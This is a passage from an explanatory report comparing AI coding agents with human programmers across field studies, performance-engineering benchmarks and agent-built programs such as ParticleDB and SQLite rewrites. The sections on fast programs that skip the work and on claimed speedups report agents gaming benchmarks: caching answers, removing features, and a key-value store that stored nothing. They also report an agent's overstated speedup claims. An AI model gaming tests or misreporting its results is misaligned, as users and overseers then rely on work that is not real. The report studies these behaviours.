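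The 49% higher rate amounts to 13 extra lines in 1,000, which sounds more manageable, and the true increase could be anywhere from 5% to 112%. Projects also differed enormously. Agent code fared worse relative to human code in projects that merged more changes without review, and the hazard ratio was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes. Lack of review may not be the cause, since careless projects may have other bad habits, but the finding makes the many agent pull requests with no recorded human reviewer look riskier.

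*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) shows why treating agents as one group can be misleading. The study covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and counts reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, in the 90 days after each merge. The table gives the revert rates and the share of pull requests that projects merged, calculated from the study's counts.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
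|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |

Codex's changes were about half as likely to be reverted as people's, while Devin's were more likely to be reverted than people's. The other three agents did not differ measurably from people. The method is rough because it looks for commit messages that mention a revert in the history of the file each pull request changed most. It could therefore count a revert of some other change to the same file, and it misses bad code that a programmer rewrites without mentioning a revert.

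A January 2026 study compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones. Projects later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added and 4.1% of those that people had added. The removed code had typically lasted 3 days if an agent added it and 34 days if a person did. Such quick removals may reflect work still in progress rather than bad code. For example, a person might merge an agent's first version and ask for a different one two days later.

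The largest collection is in *Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology (Joshi, 2026). Joshi gathered about 4.4 million pull requests by agents and 518,000 by people, and analysed 321,986 of them. Agents refactored less often than people but changed larger pieces of code when they did. Code that agents had modified was more likely to contain code smells after the merge, and developers returned to it more often. However, the typical change in maintainability metrics was similar for the two groups, as were the trends after the first period.

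### Eighty-eight ways to analyse the same code

These studies cover similar projects but disagree, and it is unclear whether the code differs or only the methods. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed how long 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests lasted. They did this in 88 defensible ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests and whether to compare code only within the same project.

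Of the 88 analyses, 44 covered Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, grouped together as agents that a developer supervises. In 24 of these, the agents' code lasted longer than human code, while 19 showed no difference and one showed the agents' code changing sooner. The advantage came mostly from Copilot. The other 44 analyses covered Devin, which works more independently, and their results depended on the method. One pull request contained 42% of all Devin's lines and was hardly touched afterwards, so when every line counted equally, Devin's code seemed to last slightly longer than human code (hazard ratio 0.90). When every pull request counted equally, it seemed to change sooner (hazard ratio 1.19).

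Statistical significance also depended on whether the analyses treated lines of code as independent. A single edit often changes many lines in one project, so those lines are not fully separate pieces of evidence. In comparisons across projects, Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 of 22 analyses when they treated lines as independent, but in only 3 when they allowed for this clustering, about as many as chance would produce.

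Xia and Miller allowed for clustering and compared code within projects, so these criticisms don't affect their result. But their bug-fix finding also depends on how repairs are distinguished from other changes. Rahman and colleagues tried to reproduce it on their own data. With simple keyword rules, which look for words such as "fix" in the description of a change, agents' code received fewer corrections than human code, with a hazard ratio of 0.68. With labels from language models, it received more, with a hazard ratio of 1.37. Neither result was statistically significant. The language models' labels agreed with human labels far better than the keywords did, so the 1.37 estimate is more reliable, and it is in the same direction as Xia and Miller's 1.49. This mildly supports the claim that agents' code needs more bug fixes, but it is not a replication.

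The two studies also differ on who makes the repairs. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the later changes to agents' code, while in Xia and Miller's data agents accounted for nearly half of the changed lines. Besides counting lines rather than changes, Xia and Miller's data run five months later and come from projects that use agents regularly. If agents are taking over the work of maintaining their own code, an agent may well be the next to work on it, which would make CodeThread's use of an agent for the later task more realistic.

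### People choose the tasks and the merges

The main weakness of field data is that people choose which tasks to give an agent, usually for a reason, and no statistical method removes this weakness. A developer may hand over a well-described routine fix and keep a delicate change to the payment system, so the two groups of tasks differ before anyone writes any code.

Suppose that 2% of easy changes and 20% of hard ones later need a repair, whoever writes them. If 90 of every 100 tasks given to agents are easy, compared with 50 of every 100 given to people, then 3.8% of the agents' changes and 11% of the people's would need a repair, only because the agents received easier tasks.

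| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Changes that need repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 90 | 10 | 3.8% |
| People | 50 | 50 | 11.0% |

The agents appear almost three times as reliable as people, although the two are equally good at every kind of task. If the agents' code needed repair 50% more often than people's on both kinds, at 3% and 30%, its overall rate would be 5.7%, and the agents would still look about twice as good as people. The bias can also favor people, for example if a team gives agents the old, messy parts of a codebase that nobody wants to touch. Without knowing how people divided the work, a reader can't tell whether a field study is biased toward agents or people.

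Kraishan notes that agents aren't assigned to tasks at random. Codex's low revert rates may reflect good code, small and well-defined requests, or users who review their merges less closely. Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so the two were doing quite different work. Xia and Miller compare agents and people within the same project, which removes differences between projects but not differences between tasks within a project.

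Merging is a second filter, since projects had accepted 43% of Copilot's pull requests and a study of merged code excludes the other 57%. If reviewers reject the worst code, what remains will look better than Copilot's usual output. Copilot's good record for code that lasts may therefore be partly due to its reviewers, who gave its pull requests more attention than those of any other agent in Kraishan's data. Reviewers filter human contributions too, but people also discard drafts before anyone else sees them.

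Lines of code may last because they are good, because nobody uses the feature, or because nobody dares to change them. Xia and Miller's separate count of bug fixes is therefore more informative than the overall rate of change, even though it depends on labels.

The code counted as human may also include some written by AI. Researchers identify agents by the signatures they leave in a project's history, but autocomplete suggestions and answers pasted from a chatbot leave none. Xia and Miller point out that some of the code they count as human probably had such help, which would make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

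## Speeding up software against expert programmers

Agents and people in real projects rarely get the same tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. Performance engineering, the work of making a program faster without changing what it does, allows a cleaner comparison. Researchers search a public project's history for a change that made the code faster, restore the code as it was just before, and ask an agent to speed it up. They then time the agent's version against the expert's, so nobody has to judge style.

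The tasks also require deep expertise. They come mostly from scientific libraries such as NumPy and pandas, where a good speedup may depend on knowing how a processor reads memory or how Python passes work to compiled C code. Models should therefore lose to the experts if the popular claim is right. They should also improve quickly if Karpathy's argument is right, because a computer can score every attempt.

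### Two benchmarks and a harmonic mean

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected 102 such changes from 10 projects for *GSO*. They used a language model to find changes that seemed to improve performance and to write tests to time them, then kept the tasks with large gains and reviewed them by hand. The agent gets the code, one test script and up to three hours. Its patch succeeds if the code still gives correct results and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup, measured partly with hidden tests. The expert patches average 108 lines, and about 60% of the tasks involve a language other than Python, such as C.

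Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-FFICIENCY*, collected 498 tasks from nine Python libraries and wrote a slow script for each by hand. The agent has to make the script run faster without breaking the project's own tests, which it must find for itself. Its score on a task is its speedup divided by the expert's. A patch that breaks a test is scored as if the agent had changed nothing, so if the expert made the script 5 times as fast, the agent scores 1/5, or 0.2.

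SWE-fficiency combines the ratios with the harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/ratio. For three tasks with ratios of 1, 1 and 0.1, that gives

3 / (1 + 1 + 10) = 0.25

The ordinary average of the same ratios is 0.7. If the expert's version of each script takes one second, the model's versions take 1, 1 and 10 seconds. The expert's code then runs all three scripts in 3 seconds and the model's code takes 12, a ratio of 0.25.

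This is a sensible way to average speeds, but one very slow result can outweigh hundreds of good ones. Ma and colleagues limit this effect by counting any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001. A task at that limit still counts as 1,000 seconds, twice as long as the expert's code would need for all 498 tasks.

### The scores since 2025

In May 2025, the best model on GSO, Claude 4.0, succeeded on less than 5% of the tasks, and GPT-4o succeeded on none. Late that year, Claude Opus 4.5 became the first to reach 25%, according to the GSO team. In the newest scores, from Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 44.1% (45 of the 102 tasks) and GPT-5.5 reached 40.2%. The list includes no Fable or GPT-6 model, so the best agents of late 2026 probably score higher.

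The best SWE-fficiency score in the paper was 0.225, also by Opus 4.5. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* listed 0.348 for MiniMax M3, the only model it covers. These scores don't reflect how models do on a typical task, although at face value they mean that models reach between a fifth and a third of the expert's speedup.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published results for both benchmarks as of 30 April 2026. The table shows five of the eight models that appear on both.

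| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency, official | Median ratio | Tasks where it beat the expert (of 498) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 | 38 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 matched the expert on the median task, and their code was faster than the expert's on 52% of the tasks. Their official scores are low because they did very badly on a few tasks. For each of the eight models, the ten worst tasks account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum in the score's denominator. Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task, which is what a model gets if the expert makes a script about 750 times as fast and the model doesn't speed it up at all. That task made up a third of the model's denominator. Its score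 on the other 497 tasks would be about 0.34 instead of 0.225.

When Chen and colleagues counted every ratio below 0.5 as 0.5, Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 and moved from third place to first, and six of the eight models changed rank. They don't propose this as the correct rule, and it would be too lenient, because users notice when a program is hundreds of times slower than it could be. The right way to score depends on how the patches will be used. The median is suitable for a team that will check and time each patch before using it, but a team that accepts patches unseen should care about the worst slowdowns.

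The same models do much worse on GSO. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of SWE-fficiency tasks but came within 5% of the expert, an easier standard, on only 27.5% of GSO tasks. One likely reason is that GSO tasks require deeper changes. In a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, the median expert patch changed 20 lines and only 12% touched code outside Python, while in GSO the median was 140 lines and 59% touched code outside Python. GSO also times the patch on inputs that the agent has not seen.

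Benchmarks are also starting to include longer tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September 2026 set of 34 tasks, some of them in performance engineering, on which agents can spend up to 20 hours. Each model tries each task five times, and the main score averages all the attempts. In one task from the first version, the company Prime Intellect asked agents to speed up a language model inside an inference engine, the software that runs a trained model. Agents worked for an average of 11 hours on each task in that version and failed at nearly all of them. The main score also covers other work, such as training a weather-forecasting model, so only the separate performance score is relevant to this comparison.

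### How the models fell short

Much of the possible speedup in a slow program comes from changing a few parts of the code, and the models often edited the wrong parts. Ma and colleagues traced each expert's speedup to the functions that produced it and found that over 68% of the gain came from functions the model never edited, though in more than half of the cases the model had opened the right file.

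The agents also stopped early. They could take up to 100 actions per task, but typically used only 30 to 50 when they ended up slower than the expert. An agent that found any measurable speedup tended to submit it, whereas an expert who knows the code can guess how much faster it could run.

Many AI edits helped only in special cases. One pandas task involved comparing columns of data, where each result is true, false or missing. The original code converted every result into a general-purpose Python object, which is slow. The expert removed that conversion for all columns and made the script 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for columns with no missing values and made the script 2.3 times as fast, which is 0.11 of the expert's speedup. Some patches were much worse, including one that returned a table unchanged instead of applying the requested operation.

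On the project's website, Shetty and colleagues give similar examples from GSO. OpenAI's o4-mini tried to speed up image blending in the Pillow library by requesting stronger compiler optimisation, which the project already used by default. The expert had written code by hand that used special processor instructions. Claude 3.5 tried to use such instructions in a different Pillow task, but its code read memory past the edge of the image and crashed.

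The models also had successes. Pillow used to count the frames in a TIFF image file by loading each one. Each frame's header gives the position of the next, so o4-mini wrote code that follows these positions and skips everything else, which made the test about 4.2 times as fast. In a pandas task that turns a column into a dictionary, GPT-5 mini achieved a speedup of 1.98, compared with 1.38 for the expert.

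*Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (Yi, Gay and Leitner, 2025) found the same unevenness in Java. Four models attempted 65 tasks from projects such as Apache Kafka. They had up to three rounds to correct code that failed its tests, but no way to time it. The human patches were clearly faster in three of the four projects, though the models sometimes had a better idea than the developer. Describing in words what was slow helped the models more than anything else in the prompt, which again suggests that finding the problem is a large part of the difficulty.

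At least for older models, finding the right optimisation is not the only difficulty. When Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini a written plan based on the expert's patch, it succeeded on only 5.7% of GSO tasks in one attempt. Chen and colleagues studied 66 tasks on which none of ten agents matched the expert, and compared the expert's patch with the best of the agents' patches. In 32 cases the agent used the same general kind of optimisation but its code was slower, often because the agent had not applied the idea widely or carefully enough.

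### What a profiler adds

An expert would begin most of these tasks with a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, noticed that agents often skipped this step, or used Python's built-in profiler, which cannot see inside compiled code. They wrote a program that supervises an agent and makes it work more like an expert:

1. A profiler interrupts the slow script 100 times a second and notes which function is running, in Python or in compiled code. A language model summarises the result for the agent.
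2. When the agent submits a patch, the supervisor runs the tests that the changed code affects and sends back any failures.
3. If the tests pass, the supervisor profiles the new code and asks the agent to continue, for up to five rounds. It keeps the fastest correct patch, even if a later one was slower.

In one GSO task, the agent had to speed up a NumPy function that replaces text in every element of an array. Its patches from the first two rounds added shortcuts and made the function 1.4 and then 2.4 times as fast. Profiling repeatedly showed that most of the time went into creating a separate object for each element, so in the third round the agent wrote a dedicated C routine, which made the function 5.6 times as fast. The fourth round reached 5.87 times and the fifth fell to 5.85, so the supervisor kept the fourth patch. An agent working without the supervisor had stopped at the first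 shortcut.

Deng and colleagues tested several setups with the same model, GPT-5.1, on GSO and on 100 randomly chosen SWE-fficiency tasks. They used GSO's 95% rule to count successes on both benchmarks and removed patches that cheated. OpenHands is the agent software that both benchmarks normally use, and Codex is OpenAI's own.

| Setup, all with GPT-5.1 | GSO | SWE-fficiency sample |
|---|---|---|
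| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
| Codex | 17.7% | 39% |
| Up to five rounds, timing only | 29.4% | 46% |
| Five rounds, timing and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Five rounds, timing and profiler | 34.4% | 57% |
| Five rounds, timing, tests and profiler | 39.2% | 74% |

Half of the gain on GSO came from making the agent try again after seeing how long its code took to run. The profiler added more, and helped most on tasks where the expert had changed compiled code. The full system succeeded on 31.7% of those tasks and OpenHands on 11.7%.

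More attempts alone would not explain the result. Deng and colleagues also ran OpenHands five times on each task and picked the best patch using the hidden tests, which a real user would not have. OpenHands then scored 26.5% on GSO at $11.01 per task, compared with 39.2% at $2.88 for PerfAgent. Adding instructions on how to use a profiler did not help on GSO, where the agent scored 16.7%.

This is good evidence that part of the expert's advantage is procedure, as Rašić argued about good programming in general. The model could already write the fast C routine, but it did not until something made it measure and keep going. Before cheating was removed, PerfAgent with GPT-5.1 scored 44.1% on GSO, the same as Opus 4.7 later scored without such a supervisor, although the two results come from different machines. Newer models may already do more of this unprompted, in which case a supervisor would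 help them less.

The 74% on SWE-fficiency is less reliable than the 39.2%, because the benchmark times a patch on the same script the agent was given. A shortcut that speeds up only that script would therefore count as a full success. The procedure's results also depend on the model. With the open model Kimi K2, PerfAgent raised the GSO score only from 3.9% to 5.9%, or two more tasks.

### When the expert's patch stops being faster

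A benchmark that compares models with an expert's speedup is reliable only if that speedup is real. Chen and colleagues reran the expert patches from GSO, SWE-fficiency and a third benchmark, SWE-Perf (140 tasks), three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. They checked whether each patch was faster than the original code in all 12 runs, and whether it still met the rule that had qualified it for the benchmark.

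| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 runs | Met the original rule in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |

SWE-Perf's median expert patch changed the running time by only 0.03%, so small disturbances decide who wins. The researchers think the change was probably so small because SWE-Perf times the projects' ordinary unit tests, which may barely use the code that the expert improved.

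The low figure for GSO looks worse than it is, because the rule requires every selected test to stay at least 1.2 times as fast in every run. Most GSO patches gave large gains, typically cutting running time by 54%, but the measured reduction varied by about 3.8 percentage points between runs. For a patch that leaves 46% of the original time, that is a variation of about 8%, more than the 5% margin GSO allows. Some of this variation cancels out when the expert's and the model's patches run on the same machine, but a model's patch could still sometimes fail even if it were exactly as good as the expert's.

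Chen and colleagues then compared ten published agents with the expert on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose expert patches had passed every check. At least one agent matched the expert on 384 tasks (85%). On all but one of the 450, at least one agent wrote a correct patch that was faster than the original code. On the 66 tasks where no agent matched the expert, the best attempt typically reached 85–88% of the expert's speedup.

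No single agent comes near 85%, and picking the best of ten patches requires reliable tests as well as timing. But the result weakens the idea that expert optimisations are out of reach for models. Some model can reach most of them on some attempt, but the models are inconsistent.

### Fast programs that skip the work

Some of the models' speedups were not real, because a program can pass its correctness tests and run quickly without doing the work. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) estimates that about 30% of the models' attempts on GSO exploited the benchmark, for example by saving answers for the known inputs or removing features. On 18% of the attempts, such a patch passed the correctness tests.

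Requiring 95% of the expert's speedup removes most of these, because crude tricks rarely reach it. Even so, 1–5% of attempts passed that threshold by exploiting the benchmark, according to the same post. Shetty and Jain therefore show GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch and the tested model's patch, ask several times whether the tested model cheated, and take the majority answer. They tuned this system by checking hundreds of its answers themselves. The GSO leaderboard now has a second column of scores that counts such patches as failures.

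In the tests by Deng and colleagues, this adjustment lowered the score of Kimi K2 with OpenHands on GSO from 9.8% to 3.9%, so more than half of its apparent successes were tricks. On the SWE-fficiency sample, the agent that saw only its own timings fell from 62% to 44%. Most of the discounted patches stored the result of the first run and returned it in later ones. The agent had been improving the timings it received, so when the researchers changed the test script to time only the first run, the number of such patches fell from 18 to 3.

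The prompt reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO* instructs agents to make general improvements and not to tailor them to the inputs in the sample script. Ma and colleagues had to add checks for code that could recognise when the benchmark was running it.

Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a blog post by an audience member, recounts an example from a keynote at a database workshop in October 2026 by Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of GSO's creators. His colleagues asked an agent to write a key-value store, a simple database like the core of Redis, and to make it as fast as possible. One version was six times as fast as any before it. The standard test they used calculates each value from its key with a fixed formula. The agent had noticed this, so its program stored nothing and recalculated each value on request.

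Stoica called this a requirement gap, a difference between what the user wants and what the instructions and tests capture. A human specialist would know without being told that a database must store its data, and Stoica asked whether anyone would think to specify it. The blogger, who works on formal specification, replied that it would be among the first things to write down.

The blogger points out that speeding up an existing program leaves less room for such gaps than writing a new one, because the old program already defines the right answers. GSO and SWE-fficiency benefit from this. A new program has no such reference unless someone supplies one. Its slowness can also go unnoticed, as with an AI-written version of the database SQLite that ran far slower than the original.

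### Claimed speedups in real projects

Outside a benchmark, a maintainer's opinion may be the only check on a speedup. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to fix a performance problem in a public project. Maintainers merged 57% of those they had decided on, and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections.

In one case, the agent Devin reported that it had cut a calendar function's running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change about an hour later, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. That was fairly typical, since only 11% of the agents' fixes came with any performance test.

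Qi and colleagues reran 30 of the merged fixes. Eighteen achieved the claimed speedup, 3 were faster but by less than claimed, and 9 showed no significant gain or were slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs that the project's tests don't cover. Of 23 rejected fixes with a reported measured improvement, only 6 still showed it when the researchers repeated the measurement, though that was a rougher trial with three runs per fix.

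In the study, the best predictors of a merge were how many of the agent's earlier pull requests the project had accepted and how readily it merged agents' work in general. Having tests did not make a merge more likely. These results offer little support for the idea that maintainers recognise good optimisations.

Qi and colleagues did not rerun any human fixes, so nobody knows whether people would do better than 18 out of 30. People are often careless about speed too. The paper cites an earlier study in which 19.6% of the changes to Hadoop, a widely used data-processing system, made something significantly slower. It also cites a comparison of pull requests about performance, in which 63.6% of those by people described how the author had checked the result, against 45.7% of those by agents.

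### Only the optimisations that worked

These benchmarks give the experts an advantage over the models because they include a human patch only if it made the program faster. SWE-fficiency keeps a task only if the gain is more than twice the spread of the measurements, and Yi and colleagues screened over 3,000 changes to find their 65. The benchmarks therefore leave out the experts' failed ideas and the slow functions they gave up on, but count all of the model's failures.

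Suppose an expert tries to speed up ten slow functions and succeeds on four. The benchmark contains only those four, so the expert scores 100%. A second expert of equal skill who matches the first on three of the four scores 75%. The 25-point gap would come entirely from how the benchmark picked its tasks.

Selection can also exaggerate the experts' gains. A patch that does little but happens to measure well on the day gets accepted, and it will look worse the next time someone measures it. This may partly explain why so many of the expert patches failed when Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements.

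The models have some advantages over the experts. The benchmark gives them a script known to be slow, which implies that it can be made faster, while the expert had to discover both facts. All the projects are public, so a model's training data may include the expert's patch. The experts, however, had no three-hour limit, and many already knew the codebase.

Two equally good engineers who work on the same tasks should each beat the other about half the time, so a model can match the expert without scoring 100%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of the SWE-fficiency tasks, which by that standard put them level with the specialists on a typical task of that kind in early 2026. They were still less reliable, since GPT-5.2 broke a test on 11% of the tasks. On GSO, where the changes are larger and often involve C, the best published score is 44%. That score is harder to interpret because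 success there requires only 95% of the expert's speedup, so an equally good engineer should succeed somewhat more than half the time.

Testing a second expert on either benchmark would replace these estimates with a measurement, but nobody has done so. Nobody has tested average programmers on them either. On 90% of the SWE-fficiency tasks, Opus 4.5 made the program faster without breaking a test. For a small firm with a slow program and no performance engineer, that may matter more than how the model compares with the expert.

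## Large programs written with agents: ParticleDB, an SQLite rewrite and the Bun port

The agents in the performance benchmarks started from a working program. In other projects, agents have written or rewritten tens or hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Nobody has run these projects as experiments, with a second team doing the same job by hand, so the evidence is a handful of cases: a new database, two imitations of SQLite, a compiler, and Bun, a toolkit that agents translated from one programming language to another. These programs differ in size and in whether their makers had anything reliable to check the code against.

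### What a database promises

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one step. Moving €20 from one account to another takes two writes, and the database should carry out both or neither. Once it confirms the commit, the change should survive a crash. Programmers call the full set of guarantees ACID, for atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability.

Isolation is about how transactions that run at the same time affect each other. Suppose a gift card holds €50 and two tills each charge €20 to it at the same moment. Each transaction reads 50, subtracts 20 and writes 30. The card now holds €30 instead of €10, an error called a lost update. A database with serializable isolation, the strictest common kind, gives the same result as if the transactions had run one after the other, so the second till would read 30 and write 10.

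Snapshot isolation is weaker. Each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction started, and the database rejects the second of two overlapping transactions that change the same record. That prevents the gift-card error. But a shop that must always keep at least one of its two tills open could still end up with none. If two cashiers check at the same moment, each sees that both tills are open and closes their own. The database accepts both changes because they affect different records.

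Losing a committed write is worse than either error, and it can happen to a single customer. The database confirms that it has recorded a payment, but the payment is later missing. The program that sent it wouldn't normally retry after receiving that confirmation.

### Ninety-six issues in ParticleDB

Kyle Kingsbury has tested databases for about thirteen years under the name Jepsen. He reads what the maker promises, sends the database a large number of operations, and looks for results that break those promises. *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (2026) reports his tests of ParticleDB, a new database from the company Orkes, which paid for the work. Orkes wrote ParticleDB to replace the databases Redis and Postgres underneath Conductor, its software for coordinating multi-step processes. ParticleDB combines ordinary tables, key-value storage, vector search and live analytics in one engine, and it accepts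 connections from programs written for Postgres or Redis.

Kingsbury found 96 issues. Some were familiar faults, such as crashes, lost data and deadlocks, in which operations wait for each other forever. Among the stranger ones, deleted tables came back in distorted form, some rows were partly invisible and impossible to delete, text turned into integers, and ParticleDB mishandled the condition "4 = 5", which no row can satisfy.

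Most of the issues needed only one server, one client and no faults, so somebody typing ordinary queries one at a time could have run into them. Difficult database errors usually appear when many clients write at once or a server crashes at a bad moment.

Orkes fixed faults during testing, and all but ten of the issues appeared resolved in the last version Kingsbury tested. Those ten included the most serious ones. ParticleDB's default mode, which lets transactions proceed without waiting and checks for conflicts when they try to commit, still lost committed writes in normal operation. Its "serializable" mode still allowed lost updates and transactions whose results contradicted their own earlier reads or writes.

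Orkes has since released version 1.1.19-rc.13, which it says fixes all the remaining problems in the report. Kingsbury's published tests don't cover that version, so they don't confirm the final fixes.

ParticleDB's documentation made the database harder to check. The home page advertised "Full ACID", but the text just below it described only snapshot isolation. The page also called ParticleDB formally proven, meaning that its design had been mathematically proved correct, but no specification for such a proof was available during the tests. Two documents contradicted each other on whether one setting for saving data was as safe as another. The maker never stated exactly what each transaction mode guaranteed, so testers, whether people or agents, had no clear standard for judging whether a result was wrong.

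### How much of it AI wrote

Jepsen's announcement describes ParticleDB as "built for and with AI", which could mean that agents wrote nearly all the code or that programmers had some help from an assistant. The announcement doesn't give the share of code written by AI, and Kingsbury's summary of the findings does not attribute any of the 96 issues to a model.

The faults have other possible explanations. The first version, 1.0.0, supported only the queries that Conductor needed, and Orkes and a few of its customers ran it in production. Orkes then restructured the database and added data types, analytics and its own network protocol, and Jepsen tested the result around the time of a quiet first launch. An expansion that large can introduce many faults, whoever writes the code.

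Jepsen also found serious faults in Conductor itself, which could accept a job and then lose it, or mark a job as completed without running it. Orkes has fixed these errors. Since both products lost work, Orkes's testing habits may explain ParticleDB's faults as much as the company's use of AI does. ParticleDB shows that a database built with AI can reach users in poor condition, but not how much better it would have been without AI.

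### Comparing Jepsen's reports

TigerBeetle, a database for financial records, looks like the natural human-written comparison. Its makers are specialists who put safety first, and Kingsbury (2025), in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, found seven crashes but only two safety issues. One made some queries with several conditions miss results, and the other gave wrong timestamps in a debugging feature. The other systems in the table, both young and established, did worse.

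| System | Test conditions | Findings | Committed writes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParticleDB, 2026 | One server | 96 issues of all kinds | Yes, in normal operation |
| TigerBeetle, 2025 | Clusters of 3 to 6 servers, with injected faults | 2 safety issues, 7 crashes | None found |
| Capela, 2025 | Clusters, mostly without faults | 3 safety issues, 14 crashes or similar errors, 4 language faults | Yes |
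| NATS JetStream | Clusters, with damaged files and power failures | Data loss, and servers that disagreed permanently | Yes, after faults |

Losing committed data is not unique to software built with AI. In *Capela dda5892*, Kingsbury (2025) tested Capela, a programming environment that stores data across several servers, before its first release, and he doesn't attribute its faults to AI in his summary. JetStream, which stores streams of messages, lost data mainly because its default setting wrote data to disk every two minutes instead of before confirming it, according to *Jepsen Analysis Reveals Data Loss Vulnerabilities in NATS JetStream 2.12.1*, published under Kingsbury's online name, aphyr. In early 2026 Kingsbury also reported lost writes in MariaDB Galera Cluster, which companies had been using for more than a decade.

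The counts in the table are only roughly comparable. TigerBeetle stores two kinds of record, accounts and the transfers between them, and has no general query language. ParticleDB has far more features, each of which can fail. The tests also differed. Kingsbury crashed TigerBeetle's servers, cut their network connections, changed their clocks and corrupted their files. The ParticleDB builds he received could not run as a cluster, so he never tested clustering, where specialists expect the worst errors. ParticleDB's count would probably have been higher if he had.

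Issue counts also ignore severity, so a lost payment and a misleading message each count as one. One of the issues in TigerBeetle's report is that its clients retry failed requests forever, which was a deliberate design decision. The more builds a maker supplies during the tests, the more chances there are for new faults to appear.

Even with these reservations, the difference between TigerBeetle and ParticleDB is too large to result from counting methods alone. Before Jepsen started work, TigerBeetle's makers had already simulated whole clusters with failing disks, clocks and networks. They knew which failures to expect and how to provoke them, so they had found many of their own bugs. That preparation takes deep expertise, which is separate from the skill of writing any particular function.

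### Correct answers, 20,000 times too slowly

An AI-written version of SQLite in Rust was far slower than the original at looking up records, even though copying an existing database should be easier than designing one. SQLite is a small database that runs inside other programs, including most phone apps. A developer's March 2026 blog post, *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code*, describes tests of the Rust version, which had about 576,000 lines, more than three times as many as SQLite. The Rust version compiled, passed all its own tests and could read and write SQLite's files, but looking up records by their key in a table of 100 rows took 1,815 ms, compared with 0.09 ms for SQLite.

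The main fault in the SQLite rewrite was that it read the whole table for every search by an integer primary key. SQLite keeps every table sorted by a hidden row number, in a tree that lets it reach any row in a few steps. If a user declares a column such as "id" to be an integer primary key, that column becomes another name for the row number, so SQLite can use the tree to find id = 50. The rewrite had a working tree and a working search function, but the part that plans each query recognised only the three built-in names for the row number, so it didn't use the tree for searches by "id".

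The missed connection explains only a small part of the slowdown. Looking up each of 100 rows by reading the whole table takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 row comparisons, while the tree needs about seven steps per lookup, or 700 in all. That makes the full reads about 14 times slower, but the program was about 20,000 times slower. Most of the rest came from many choices that were each defensible on their own. The program copied and recompiled the query each time it ran, made a new copy of each block of data it read, and reloaded its description of the tables after each statement.

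This fits Sanfilippo's distinction between locally good code and good overall design. A reviewer might approve any one of these functions on its own. The tests checked the answers, which were right, and nobody had told the agents to compare the program's speed with SQLite's. Timing a few common queries on both programs would have exposed the fault within minutes.

A smaller project failed on correctness. In *building sqlite with a small swarm*, a programmer had Claude, Codex and Gemini build an SQLite-like engine of about 19,000 lines. It passed 282 tests, which the models had also written. The programmer did not try SQLite's own test suite because the engine would certainly have failed it. A commenter pointed out that the engine returned "NULLhello" when joining a missing value to the word "hello". SQL treats a missing value as unknown, so joining anything to it should give another unknown.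 None of the 282 tests had caught this violation of a basic rule of the language.

Metadata's post *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026) explains why such tests are weak. Checking a program against a specification finds errors because people wrote the two separately, so they disagree wherever one is wrong. If a model derives both from the same understanding, they agree even when that understanding is mistaken. The post describes PICK, a tool from Brown University that adds a check by the user. A model proposes several readings of a request, and the tool finds concrete situations in which the readings differ and asks the user which result is right.

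### A compiler with GCC beside it

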